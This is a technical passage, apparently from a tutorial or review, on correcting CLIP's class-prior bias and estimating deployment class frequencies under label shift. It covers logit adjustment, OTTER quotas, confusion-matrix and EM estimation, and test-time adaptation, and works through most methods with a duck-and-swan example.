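corrected score of class y = s(y) − log b(y) + log P_deploy(y)

Here s(y) is the cosine similarity multiplied by the model's scaling constant (100 for CLIP). The prediction is the class with the highest corrected score, and a softmax over the corrected scores gives class probabilities.

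Suppose CLIP's implied prior favours ducks over swans by 2 to 1, and it gives the distant white bird 40% for duck and 60% for swan. At the lake with 3 ducks to 7 swans, the correction gives 0.4 × 0.3/(2/3) = 0.18 for duck and 0.6 × 0.7/(1/3) = 1.26 for swan. Dividing by the total gives the correct probability of a swan at this lake, 87.5%.

Multiplying the similarities by 100 before subtracting log b matters because the similarities of two competing classes may differ by only 0.01, while log 2 is about 0.69. A correction applied to the raw similarities would outweigh the differences that come from the image.

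Both papers leave out the last term of the formula in their experiments because most test sets have about the same number of images in each class. In a real deployment, we have to put it back.

### Measuring the bias with labelled images

Zhu, Cui and colleagues offer two ways to estimate b from a small labelled sample. The first is to choose the values of b that minimise the model's loss on the sample. This works if the sample has equal numbers of each class. If the sample's class frequencies match those in deployment instead, the fitted values already include them, and adding log P_deploy would count them twice.

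The second method starts from the model's average probabilities for each class. Suppose that on labelled photos of ducks, CLIP gives duck 90% on average, and on labelled photos of swans it gives duck 30%. If the scores are right for some mix with a share q of ducks, then CLIP's average probability of duck over that mix must also be q:

q = 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q)

The solution is q = 0.75, so the implied prior is 3 ducks to 1 swan. With more classes, the equation becomes q = Pq, where each column of the matrix P holds the average probabilities for the photos of one class. We can solve it by starting with equal shares and repeatedly multiplying by P. In the example, the share of ducks rises from 50% to 60%, 66%, 69.6% and so on, converging to 75%.

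Averaging the model's probabilities over a balanced sample underestimates the bias, because it is the same as stopping after the first multiplication, at 60%. Zhu, Cui and colleagues demonstrated this by training ordinary classifiers on two classes mixed in known proportions, from 1:9 to 9:1. Both of their methods came close to the true proportions, while simple averaging was far off. The test confirms the arithmetic for a model that does learn its training mix. For CLIP, b is better understood as a list of which classes the model scores too high and by how much.

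With 16 labelled images per class, the first method raised the accuracy of a CLIP model by 1.6 points on average over 11 datasets, and the second by 2.9 points, from 59.1% to 62.0%. Both methods helped on every dataset. Values of b measured on one CLIP model also raised the ImageNet accuracy of two larger ones, from 68.3% to 69.4% and from 75.6% to 76.4%. Measuring b once may therefore be enough for a family of models trained on the same data.

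Anyone with enough labels to fine-tune CLIP can combine the fine-tuned model with the zero-shot one. Zhu, Cui and colleagues add the two models' scores and subtract two priors, the one implied by the zero-shot model and the class frequencies of the fine-tuning data. This gave 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.3% for the fine-tuned model alone.

### Measuring the bias without labels

If a class name scores high on every image, its average score over many unrelated images should reveal that. Allingham and colleagues use this idea to choose among prompt templates. Without a correction, their ranking for ImageNet favoured templates that mention a person practising or using something, although the classes are mostly objects and animals. They correct each score by subtracting its average over two equally weighted sets, the test images and 20,000 images from LAION-400M. Subtracting the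 LAION average alone changed the correlation with word frequency from 0.09 to −0.03.

Class scores need more care than templates. As with captions, subtracting the average over the test images would penalise a class for being common in deployment. Using LAION images instead avoids this problem, but they may be unlike the images in deployment. Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested this on eight kinds of animal, with 50 images of each, using an open version of CLIP. On photos, subtracting the LAION averages raised accuracy from 97.00% to 97.50%. On sketches, it lowered accuracy from 92.25% to 89.50%, while subtracting a bias estimated from sketches raised it to 93.00%. The gains of 2 and 3 images out of 400 are too small to mean much, but the loss is 11 images. They estimated that the model's bias towards "horse" was the largest of the eight animals in photos and the smallest in sketches, so it makes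 sense to measure the bias on the kind of image we expect in deployment.

Frolic, the method of Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, does this without labels. It solves the equation q = Pq with the model's own guesses in place of the labels:

1. Sort the unlabelled deployment images by the class the model predicts.
2. Average the model's probabilities within each group to get P, and solve for b.
3. Subtract log b from the scores, sort the images again by the new predictions, and repeat until b hardly changes.

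On ImageNet, accuracy stopped improving after about six rounds. The correction alone raised CLIP's average accuracy on ten other datasets from 65.1% to 68.4%. It added only 0.7 points, from 70.4% to 71.1%, when the class scores had already been improved by modelling how the embeddings of each class vary. As with the better descriptions in the OTTER test, much of the apparent prior goes away once the classes are represented better.

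Using true labels instead of the guesses would have added another 1.0 point on average over eleven datasets. The loss could be larger when class frequencies in deployment are uneven. At a lake full of swans, for example, the group of images labelled "duck" may consist mostly of swans. The method also fails for any class that the model never predicts, because that class's group is empty.

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues report that the full Frolic method, including its improved class scores, beats a simple average over the test images by 1.6 points. The simple average reached 69.3% on the ten datasets. It is unclear from the paper whether they applied this average to plain CLIP. If they did, it did better than Frolic's correction alone, which reached 68.4%.

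### OTTER: filling quotas

Shin and colleagues avoid estimating b altogether. OTTER takes a batch of images and the frequency of each class, and assigns labels so that every class gets exactly its share. It uses optimal transport, a method for moving goods from a set of sources to a set of destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the sources are images and the destinations are classes:

1. Compute the model's probability for each image and class. The cost of giving an image a certain label is minus the logarithm of that probability, so unlikely labels are expensive.
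2. Set a quota for each class equal to its deployment frequency. If there are n images, each has a weight of 1/n.
3. Find the transport plan, a table with a row for each image and a column for each class. Each row must add up to 1/n and each column to the quota of its class. Among all such tables, choose the one with the lowest total cost.
4. Give each image the class with the largest number in its row.

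In their example, the model gives one image probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for classes 1 and 2, and another image 0.1 and 0.9. The first image belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2, but picking the higher probability puts both in class 2. If each class has a quota of one image, there are only two ways to assign them:

| First image | Second image | Product of probabilities | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
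| Class 1 | Class 2 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1.02 |
| Class 2 | Class 1 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 2.81 |

The first option is cheaper, and it gets both images right.

Because of the quotas, OTTER also doesn't need to know the model's prior. Suppose the model's scores for class 2 were all twice as high. Each row of the table uses class 2 exactly once, so both products would double and the first option would still win. In general, when quotas are fixed, multiplying one class's scores by a constant changes the cost of every possible plan by the same amount. Replacing CLIP's constant of 100 with 50 doesn't change the best plan either, since it only rescales the differences in cost between plans. OTTER's result therefore doesn't depend on CLIP's implied prior or its overall level of confidence, which are the two things we know least about in CLIP.

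### Correct frequencies can still be the wrong quotas

Shin and colleagues prove that OTTER gives the same answers as the best possible classifier for the deployment if the change is pure label shift, the model is calibrated on its training distribution with no ties between classes, and the class frequencies are correct.

Their proof also assumes, although the theorem doesn't state it, that the quotas match the shares in which the best classifier would *predict* each class, which can differ from the true shares. Suppose a batch contains 100 photos that resemble the distant white bird, 75 of ducks and 25 of swans, and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. Answering "duck" every time is the best strategy and gets 75 photos right. With the correct quotas of 75 and 25, OTTER has to label 25 photos "swan" more or less at random, so we expect 75 × 0.75 + 25 × 0.25 = 62.5 right answers. Exact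 quotas suit a model that separates the classes well, but they can reduce accuracy when many photos are ambiguous.

Prior matching, the main alternative in their experiments, avoids this problem in principle. It gives each class a weight and adjusts the weights until the average corrected *probability* of each class equals its frequency. If the model already gives each of the 100 photos 75% for duck, the average is right and nothing changes. But the method depends on well-calibrated probabilities, and Shin and colleagues found the fitting highly sensitive to its settings. On Caltech256, an image dataset covering 256 kinds of object, prior matching's accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 79.8% for unmodified CLIP.

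A second theorem deals with wrong inputs. Let π be the plan that the correct quotas and costs would give, and π̂ the plan we actually get. Then

‖π − π̂‖² ≤ κ² × (quota error² + cost error² + suboptimality²)

where the suboptimality term measures how far the solution found with the wrong inputs is from being optimal. The constant κ is finite but hard to compute, so the formula tells us that small errors in the quotas have limited effects without saying how limited.

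A simpler bound is more useful in practice. However good the model is, the fraction of wrong labels is at least half the sum of the absolute differences between each class's quota and its true share. If 30% of the birds are ducks and the rest are swans, a 50% quota for ducks makes at least 20% of the labels wrong, because the extra birds labelled as ducks must be swans.

### How much of the gain depends on the frequencies supplied

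Using each test set's true class frequencies as quotas, OTTER raised CLIP's accuracy on all 17 image datasets tested, by 4.8 points on average. Shin and colleagues state that it beat baselines such as prior matching on 17 of 21 datasets, a total that includes four text datasets, but their main results show it ahead of prior matching on all 21. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fitting of prior matching failed badly on some of the datasets. Logit adjustment with the same frequencies would be a better comparison.

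In at least eight of the 17 image datasets, the largest class has at most 1.14 times as many images as the smallest. On these datasets, a method that assumes equal class frequencies is almost exactly right, so it has nearly the same advantage as a method that is given the true frequencies. The experiments with Generalized Logit Adjustment and Frolic mostly have this advantage too. They show that evening out CLIP's predictions across classes helps when the classes are equally frequent, which we can't expect at a lake or in a shop. OTTER's gains were larger on four clearly uneven datasets, averaging 6.6 points, but again only because it received the true frequencies.

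Shin and colleagues also ran OTTER with frequencies estimated from CLIP's predictions and ten labelled images per class. The table compares accuracy (%) on six of the datasets. The last column is the smallest percentage of labels that the estimated quotas force to be wrong.

| Dataset | CLIP | OTTER, true frequencies | OTTER, estimated frequencies | Quota error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 objects) | 88.3 | 91.7 | 87.5 | 7 |
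| Caltech101 (101 objects) | 79.8 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 13 |
| ImageNet | 60.2 | 62.9 | 57.7 | 18 |
| Pets | 83.8 | 88.8 | 71.4 | 22 |
| Textures | 39.0 | 44.4 | 31.2 | 44 |
| SUN397 (397 scenes) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 25.6 | 50 |

Accuracy fell below that of unmodified CLIP on 13 of the 17 image datasets, and the average change was a 4.0-point drop. So using the wrong frequencies lowers accuracy nearly as much as using the right ones raises it. On the pet photos, where the breeds are about equally common, assuming equal frequencies would have been far better than estimating them.

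The estimates were better when they came from a simple classifier trained on the labelled images. Applying OTTER to that classifier's own scores raised its accuracy by about 1.3 points on average. In another test, the true frequencies were deliberately distorted, with quota errors of up to 20%, and accuracy generally fell linearly as the error grew.

Even correct long-run frequencies can be wrong for a small batch. Suppose someone uploads ten photos from the lake with 3 ducks to 7 swans, and seven of them happen to show ducks. With quotas of three ducks and seven swans, OTTER must label at least four of the duck photos "swan", even if the model gives every photo's correct label a 99% probability. Logit adjustment with the same frequencies would only lower a duck's probability from 99% under an even prior to 97.7%, so the photo would still be labeled "duck".

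That upload was unusual, but random variation alone also causes errors. In random batches of ten from this lake, the number of ducks differs from three by 1.1 on average, so at least 11% of the labels must be wrong. In batches of 1,000, that minimum is about 1%.

### One image at a time

OTTER can't label photos one at a time as they arrive, because its quotas apply to a whole batch. Shin and colleagues therefore propose R-OTTER. They run OTTER on an unlabelled batch, treat its answers as true labels, and learn the class weights that best reproduce them. To label a new photo, they multiply the model's probabilities by these weights and divide by the total. If the conditions for OTTER hold, the ideal weights are P_deploy/P_train, so R-OTTER learns the factors for logit adjustment without labelled data.

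In practice, R-OTTER achieved less than a third of OTTER's average gain and did worse than unmodified CLIP on 8 of the 17 image datasets. Those eight all have 196 or more classes. R-OTTER helped on the other nine, which have at most 102 classes, though on two of them by only 0.1 points. Shin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to poor generalisation from the first batch to new images. That would fit this pattern, since hundreds of weights are hard to learn from a few images per class.

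### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on how far we trust the frequencies.

| Deployment frequencies | Labelled images | How images arrive | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Several per class | Any | Logit adjustment, with b from the equation q = Pq |
| Reliable | None | Large batches | OTTER, if few images are ambiguous |
| Reliable | None | One at a time | R-OTTER for up to about 100 classes, otherwise logit adjustment with b from Frolic |
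| A guess | Several per class, in the deployment mix | Any | Fit one offset per class to the labelled images |
| A guess | None | Any | Logit adjustment with the guess moved towards equal frequencies, and no quotas |

If we can only guess the deployment frequencies, logit adjustment is safer than a quota because an error in the frequencies mainly affects ambiguous photos, while a wrong quota can also change the predictions for clear ones. We could also estimate the frequencies from unlabelled images, but the results above show how accurate the estimate must be before we use it as a quota.

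Sometimes we know the frequencies because we set them ourselves. Language models tend to favour certain letters in multiple-choice questions. Shin and colleagues shuffled the options so that each letter was correct about equally often, then had OTTER assign each letter to an equal share of the questions. On a set of science questions, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 36.0% to 45.5%, while stronger models gained at most about 2 points. The same method should work for a generative vision-language model that answers by letter, though these experiments used only text.

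All the image results in this section come from versions of CLIP, so we can't infer from them how skewed the contrastive models of 2025 and 2026 are. We can measure a particular model's skew by running it on equal numbers of labelled images per class and solving q = Pq. If b is nearly even, we can leave it out of the correction and add only log P_deploy.

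## Estimating and tracking deployment frequencies without labels

At most lakes nobody has counted the birds, so we have to estimate the deployment frequencies from unlabelled photos. Counting the model's answers gives the wrong result because its mistakes rarely cancel out. Suppose a model answers "swan" for 80% of swans and 10% of ducks. If 70% of the birds are swans and the rest are ducks, it answers "swan" for 0.8 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 59% of the photos, which is 11 percentage points too low.

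### Working backwards from the model's answers

Lipton and colleagues correct the count by solving for the true share. If q is the share of swans, the share of "swan" answers is

0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)

We observe 59%, so 0.7q = 0.49 and q = 70%. This assumes label shift, under which the rates of 80% and 10% are the same at every lake.

With more classes, there is one equation for each possible answer. The rates form a confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true class. Lipton and colleagues solve directly for the importance weights w, the ratios of deployment frequency to frequency in a labelled sample. If that sample has 9 ducks for every swan, 8% of it consists of swans that the model calls "swan" and 9% of ducks that it calls "swan". The equations are

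0.08 w(swan) + 0.09 w(duck) = 0.59

0.02 w(swan) + 0.81 w(duck) = 0.41

and the solution is w(swan) = 7 and w(duck) = 1/3, the same ratios that we used to correct the scores at this lake. The method uses only the model's answers, so the scores behind them can be biased or badly calibrated. That suits CLIP, whose prior we don't know.

The estimate has a sampling error because the 59% comes from a limited number of photos. With 1,000 photos, the standard error of the 59% is √(0.59 × 0.41/1,000), or 1.6 points. To get from the share of answers to the share of swans, we divide by 0.7, the difference between the two rates, which raises the standard error to 2.2 points. When the model confuses the birds more often, this difference shrinks and the error grows quickly. The table assumes 70% swans and 1,000 photos.

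| Swans called "swan" | Ducks called "swan" | Difference | Standard error of the estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 90 points | 1.6 points |
| 80% | 10% | 70 points | 2.2 points |
| 60% | 30% | 30 points | 5.3 points |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 16 points |

The model in the last row would need about 50,000 photos to match the precision that the model in the second row reaches with 1,000.

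For a rare class, even a small error is large compared with the class's share. If only 1% of the birds are swans, the standard error for the model in the second row is 1.4 points, so we can't tell from 1,000 photos whether the share is 0% or 3%. The correction multiplies the odds by the estimated frequency, so an estimate of 3% instead of 1% would triple them.

We have also assumed that the rates of 80% and 10% are exact. If we measured them on 100 swans and 100 ducks, their standard errors would be 4 and 3 points, and the error of the estimated share would rise from 2.2 to about 4.8 points. More unlabelled photos can't bring it below 4.2 points.

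Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound that has the same two parts. With high probability,

squared error of w ≤ (C/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where n is the number of labelled images, m the number of unlabelled ones, k the number of classes, and σ the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is close to zero if the model hardly distinguishes some classes. The bound doesn't specify the constant C, so it tells us what makes the error grow but not how large it will be. The factor ‖w‖² means that a large change in frequencies is harder to estimate. For this reason, Lipton and colleagues recommend a labelled sample with equal numbers of each class if we don't know what to expect.

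When σ is too small, Lipton and colleagues' procedure sets all weights to 1, which leaves the model uncorrected. We can often avoid this by merging classes that the model can't separate, such as two kinds of warbler. We lose the separate frequencies of the merged classes but keep good estimates for the rest. We can also average the model's probabilities instead of counting its answers, which helps if the model never ranks a class first but still gives it a higher probability on photos of that class than on other photos. The equations can also have a negative solution. If the model answers "swan" for only 8% of photos, q is −3%, and Lipton and colleagues would replace it with 0.

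### When the training data are closed

We can measure the two rates in the confusion matrix on any labelled photos in which the birds look as they do in deployment, even if the photos aren't from the model's training data. Lipton and colleagues point out that the classifier may be one already in use, trained on old data unrelated to either distribution we want to compare. For a commercial vision-language model, 100 labelled photos of each bird from last season would be enough.

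Photos from a web search are a riskier choice because many are clean close-ups. Suppose the model recognises 80% of the swans in such photos but only 60% of those at the lake, and mislabels 10% of ducks as swans in both. If 70% of the birds at the lake are swans, the model labels 45% of the photos "swan", and the equation with the web-photo rates gives a swan share of 50%. Estimates of sampling error would not reveal this mistake.

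Estimating the confusion matrix takes more labelled images when there are many classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the matrix has a million entries, and ten labelled images per class are too few to estimate them reliably. It makes sense to estimate frequencies for 20 or 30 groups of classes first, and to divide a group further only if the model distinguishes its members well.

### Expectation-maximisation

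Counting answers treats a swan with a score of 51% the same as one with a score of 99%. The expectation-maximisation (EM) method, which Saerens and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2002, uses the scores themselves. It alternates between two steps:

1. Multiply each photo's class scores by the current estimate of the deployment frequencies, divide by the model's prior, and rescale them to add up to 1.
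2. Average the corrected scores over all photos, and use the result as the new estimate.

We start with the model's prior as the estimate, so the first round leaves the scores unchanged. Here are the probabilities of a swan in each of five photos over three rounds, for a model with an even prior.

| Photo | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| B | 90% | 92% | 93% |
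| C | 75% | 80% | 82% |
| D | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| E | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| New estimate | 57% | 60% | 61% |

In round 2, for example, we multiply the odds of swan by 57/43. This raises photo C's odds from 3 to almost 4, a probability of 80%. The estimate eventually settles at about 62%. The average of the original scores is too low because each score still includes the even prior, which pulls the ambiguous photos towards 50%. With only five photos, 62% is a very rough estimate.

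The method searches for the frequencies that make the observed photos most probable. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* proves that this likelihood is concave, so it has no separate local peaks where the procedure could get stuck. Each round takes time proportional to the number of photos times the number of classes, so processing even a large collection takes little compute.

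EM needs calibrated scores. Suppose the model that calls 80% of swans and 10% of ducks "swan" is very overconfident and always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Multiplying such extreme scores by the estimated frequencies hardly changes them, so at the lake with 70% swans, EM settles at 59%, the same as the simple count. On a sample with equal numbers of both birds, this model's "swan" answers are right 89% of the time, and 18% of the birds it calls ducks are swans. If we use 89% and 18% as the probabilities of a swan for those two answers, EM gives exactly 70%.

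Those replacement scores come straight from the confusion matrix, so the two methods are closely related. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) show in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the confusion-matrix method is roughly EM with this coarse calibration, which gives all photos with the same answer the same score. The confusion-matrix method is less precise because it discards the differences between those photos. They also show that EM converges to the true frequencies if the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible. With limited data, EM's error comes partly from miscalibration and partly from estimation, and only the estimation part shrinks as more deployment photos arrive.

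The usual way to calibrate a classifier is temperature scaling, which divides all of its scores by one constant before the softmax. This can fix general overconfidence but not a preference for particular classes, and such a preference can easily make EM estimate a change in frequency that hasn't occurred. The bias-corrected version in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* adds a constant for each class, fitted on labelled data. With this version, EM did at least as well as the confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, small photos and retinal scans.

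The paper also recommends using the model's average score on the labelled sample as the prior, instead of the sample's actual class frequencies. If the model gives swans an average score of 55% on a balanced sample, EM with a prior of 50% would estimate an increase in swans even when nothing has shifted. EM with a prior of 55% would return the prior unchanged.

For CLIP, we can fit the temperature and class constants on a class-balanced, labelled sample of photos like those we expect in deployment. The calibrated scores then have a nearly uniform prior over classes, whatever the unreleased training data contained.

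### Starting with the confident photos

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose a method that first counts the model's most confident answers and takes this count as the initial frequencies. It then corrects the answers for the remaining photos one by one, from most to least confident, adding each new answer to the count. Finally, it uses the resulting frequencies to correct the answers for all the photos and counts them again.

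The method starts by accepting a share of photos equal to the model's lowest recall on any class. If that recall is 80%, it accepts the 80% of photos on which the model is most confident. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that, under label shift, overall accuracy can't fall below the lowest recall. That doesn't guarantee that the model is right about all the accepted photos, so the threshold is best seen as a reasonable rule of thumb.

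They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with class frequencies so uneven that a few classes usually made up most of the test set. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated frequency ratios, multiplied by 1,000, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration. The confusion-matrix method shown is regularised.

| Method | No calibration | Temperature only | Temperature and class constants |
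|---|---|---|---|
| Counting answers | 50.1 | – | – |
| Confusion matrix | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| EM | 14.1 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Incremental update | 12.6 | 7.6 | 2.1 |

Calibration matters more here than the choice between EM and the new method. Without class constants, the confusion-matrix method gives the best estimates, so it is the safer choice for a model whose scores we haven't checked.

The new method counts one whole answer for each photo, which could cause errors when many photos are ambiguous. If 100 photos each have a 75% probability of showing a duck, it counts 100 ducks, while EM counts 75. Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, which contain few ambiguous images, and they didn't test a vision-language model. EM therefore seems a better choice for species that look alike.

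Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting the scores with the estimated frequencies raised accuracy only slightly under the most extreme shifts and made no significant difference under milder ones. Under the extreme shifts, average recall across classes fell considerably. We should expect this drop from a correct adjustment, because at a lake with very few ducks, calling the ambiguous birds swans gives more right answers in total but misses more of the ducks. Someone using a camera trap to find a rare species may prefer to look for candidates with the uncorrected scores and use the estimated frequencies only for the population count.

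### Label Shift Aware adaptation

Han and colleagues' Label Shift Aware adaptation applies EM to a stream of photos that CLIP must label one at a time. It doesn't change the model's weights and stores only the scores of past photos. For each new photo, it re-estimates the class frequencies and uses them to correct that photo's scores. Since the class frequencies in CLIP's training data are unknown, the method assumes that CLIP has a uniform prior over the classes.

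Early in the stream, the frequency estimates would be very unreliable without smoothing. Han and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, which acts like adding imaginary photos to the count. With 1,000 real photos and 250 imaginary ones, the real photos have a weight of 0.8. If the real photos' corrected scores average 70% for swan and half the imaginary photos are swans, one round of EM gives 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. Smoothing also keeps a rare class's estimated frequency from reaching zero, which would rule the class out for every later photo.

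The weight of the real photos grows in proportion to how much of the stream has passed. After 100 of 1,000 photos, it is 0.08 in this example, whereas a plain count with 250 imaginary photos would give 100/350, or 0.29. The method is therefore very cautious at first. It also needs to know the total length of the stream, which a shop or a camera trap can't provide. The plain count doesn't have this problem. (In the published formula, the sum over the photos seen so far also has the total length as its denominator, so the frequencies add up to less than 1 until the stream ends. Anyone implementing the method should probably divide by the number of photos seen so far.)

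The method raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 68.81% to 71.30% on ImageNet, and its average accuracy on 13 other datasets from 65.96% to 67.28%. These gains need careful interpretation because the method's final step divides each class score by the estimated class frequency, whereas correcting for label shift with an even training prior requires multiplying by it. The EM step does multiply by the frequencies when it estimates them.

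Dividing by the estimated frequencies can still be right when the classes are equally common in deployment, as they are in ImageNet's test images. Any unevenness in the estimates must then come from the model or from chance. Suppose CLIP gives duck a probability of 90% on every duck photo and 30% on every swan photo. On a stream with equal numbers of both, EM with an even prior estimates that 81% of the photos are ducks. Dividing by this figure lowers the inflated duck scores, while multiplying would inflate them further. We would therefore expect dividing to produce a gain on ImageNet, and the gain shows that the method can remove CLIP's bias without labels.

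On an uneven stream, dividing penalises classes for being common. Take a model without bias at the lake with 70% swans, and a photo to which it gives a 75% probability of swan:

| Correction | Swan | Duck | Corrected probability of swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525 | 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 | 87.5% |
| Divide | 0.75 / 0.7 = 1.07 | 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.83 | 56% |

This photo keeps its label either way, but dividing changes the label from "swan" to "duck" for every photo with an original swan score between 50% and 70%. For instance, a photo with a score of 65% has an 81% true probability of showing a swan at this lake, but the method would label it "duck".

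Han and colleagues report no results on deliberately uneven streams in their main text, so the experiments don't show whether the method can track changing frequencies. To track them, we would first have to measure CLIP's bias on a balanced labelled sample and remove it, then estimate the frequencies from the corrected scores and multiply those scores by the estimates.

### Recentred images and several labels per photo

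*Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Seol, Shin and colleagues, 2026) corrects both the image embeddings and the class scores. Images in a set of sketches or satellite pictures tend to have embeddings that are all shifted in a similar direction. To correct this, the method groups the unlabelled embeddings into overlapping clusters and subtracts a weighted average of the cluster means from each embedding. It then averages the predicted class probabilities over all images, giving confident predictions more weight, and divides each class's score by that class's average.

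Over ten datasets, accuracy with CLIP ViT-B/16 rose from 64.59% to 68.72%. The score correction alone reached 68.35% and the recentring alone 67.01%, so their gains overlap a good deal. Some of the improvement may come from neither, because the 64.59% for unmodified CLIP is taken from an earlier paper, while the new method also averages several prompts per class and adds a mirrored copy of each image. Seol and colleagues chose the recentring settings by accuracy on labelled validation images, so someone without labels would have to guess them.

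This method also divides, so it has the same problem on uneven streams as Label Shift Aware adaptation. Giving confident predictions more weight doesn't help, because at a lake full of swans, most confident predictions are correct "swan" answers.

The methods so far assume that each photo has one correct label. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors*, deal with photos that contain several things. CLIP may recognise a tennis scene but also give high scores to squash and badminton rackets. Their method takes the label with the highest score as an anchor, provided its probability is above 50%, and corrects every other label k with

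new score of k = old score of k + log [ P(k | anchor) / P(k) ]

The added term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two labels. If tennis rackets appear in 2% of all photos but in 40% of those with a tennis ball, a tennis-ball anchor adds log 20, or about 3, to the racket's score. The method estimates these frequencies from CLIP's scores on earlier photos.

Li and colleagues measured performance by mean average precision, which is high when photos that contain an object score higher for its label than photos that don't. Over five test sets, it rose from 62.61 to 71.79 with CLIP ViT-B/16. The correction depends on having the right anchor. When the anchor was wrong, mean average precision fell from 24.9 to 21.2 on one test set with 20 labels, and from 23.9 to 20.4 on another. On sets with about 80 labels, a wrong anchor did no harm on average, perhaps because it was often close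 to the right one, as when an oven in a kitchen was mistaken for a refrigerator.

The method treats two labels as occurring together if CLIP gives both a substantial probability in the same photo. This can happen because both objects are present or because CLIP can't distinguish them, so the estimated frequencies partly reflect confusion between labels. For example, a squash racket and a tennis racket could get a high PMI because they look alike. The correction can also suppress a true but unusual combination, such as a swan in a library, which CLIP already tends to handle poorly.

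### When corrections reinforce themselves

A method that updates its estimate as photos arrive can amplify its own mistakes. Suppose every photo is so blurry that the model gives both birds 50%, and by chance our first estimate is 60% swans. After correction, each photo has a 60% probability of swan. If we treat these corrected scores as the model's original scores and repeat the procedure, the probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, even though the photos contain no evidence for swans.

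EM avoids this because it starts each update from the original scores. In this example its estimate would stay at 60%, since the photos provide no evidence for a higher or lower figure. Li and colleagues likewise update their frequencies only from CLIP's uncorrected scores, so that a wrong correction on one photo can't affect the next.

The danger is greater for methods that retrain parts of the model on its own predictions. If the model predicts one class slightly too often, it produces more training examples for that class, which strengthens the bias, until it assigns nearly everything to a few classes. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 photos with added noise, blur and similar damage. On photos with heavy random noise, CLIP was right 37.9% of the time. After continuous training with TENT,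 a widely used method that makes a model more confident in its own answers, accuracy fell to 16.2%, not much better than the 10% expected from guessing.

Huang and colleagues train the model less aggressively. Instead of supporting only the top answer, their method supports every class with a score close to it, and trains the model to score these classes above the strongest of the rest. This alone lowered average accuracy over 15 kinds of damage from 61.1% for unmodified CLIP to 58.2%. They then kept a running count of how often each class had been the top answer in earlier updates, and weakened the update for classes with a high count. This raised accuracy to 77.4%.

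Correcting the output scores as well raised accuracy only slightly more, to 77.9%. This second guard keeps a running average of each class's predicted probability. After each batch, it slightly lowers the score of any class whose average is above the mean for all classes. These reductions accumulate, so they stop only when all classes have the same average probability. That is the right target on CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common. At the lake with 70% swans, the guard would keep lowering the swan scores until swans averaged 50%. To use it there, we would have to replace the equal target with an estimate of the true frequencies that doesn't come from the retrained model.

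These four 2026 test-time methods all ran on versions of CLIP, so we can't infer from their results how well they would work on newer contrastive models or on generative ones.

### Choosing a window

When frequencies change over time, we can estimate them from a window of recent photos. A longer window reduces sampling error but makes the estimate more out of date. Lipton and colleagues describe this trade-off but don't quantify it. Suppose the lake's camera takes 100 photos a day, the model recognises 80% of swans and labels 10% of ducks "swan", and the share of swans rises by 1 percentage point per day. The table gives all errors in percentage points.

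| Window | Sampling error | Error from old photos | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 5 days | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 10 days | 2.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 30 days | 1.3 | 14.5 | 14.6 |

A window of about five days is best here. If the share rose ten times more slowly, the best window would be about three weeks. We rarely know the rate of change in advance, but we can estimate it from last year's data or compare the estimates from a short and a long window. If the two estimates differ by much more than their sampling error, the long window is too long.

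The calculation assumes that the photos are independent. But a swan resting in front of a camera may appear in ten nearly identical photos. If every visit produces ten photos, 1,000 photos contain only about 100 separate observations, and the standard error rises from 2.2 to 7 points. We should count each visit once, or at least use the number of visits when we calculate the error.

For common classes, a rough estimate is often good enough to correct the scores. If we estimate 60% swans instead of 70%, the photo that originally scored 75% gets a corrected score of 82% instead of 87.5%. If we estimate 80%, it gets 92%. Its label stays the same in both cases.

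### Setting an alarm

If frequencies change only occasionally, constant correction adds noise between changes. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting only when a test shows that a shift has probably occurred. The test compares the histogram of the model's recent answers with one from a reference period. Under label shift, if the confusion matrix is invertible, the expected histogram changes exactly when the class frequencies change.

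They tried this on handwritten digits, removing some of the 5s from the reference data. With half of them removed, the test on the model's answers detected the change more reliably than a test that compared the images directly. The test on the answers also became more sensitive when they trained the classifier for longer.

Suppose a lake normally has equal numbers of ducks and swans, and a model answers "swan" for 80% of swan photos and 10% of duck photos. It then answers "swan" for 45% of all photos. With 1,000 photos a week, the standard error of that share is 1.6 points. An alarm set at three standard errors goes off if the share moves by more than 4.7 points, which corresponds to a change of 6.7 points in the true share of swans. Chance alone would trigger it about once in seven years. At two standard errors, there would be two or three false alarms a year. In practice, the limits should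 come from the variation between weeks when the mix of birds is stable, because repeated photos of the same bird make the answers vary more than independent photos would.

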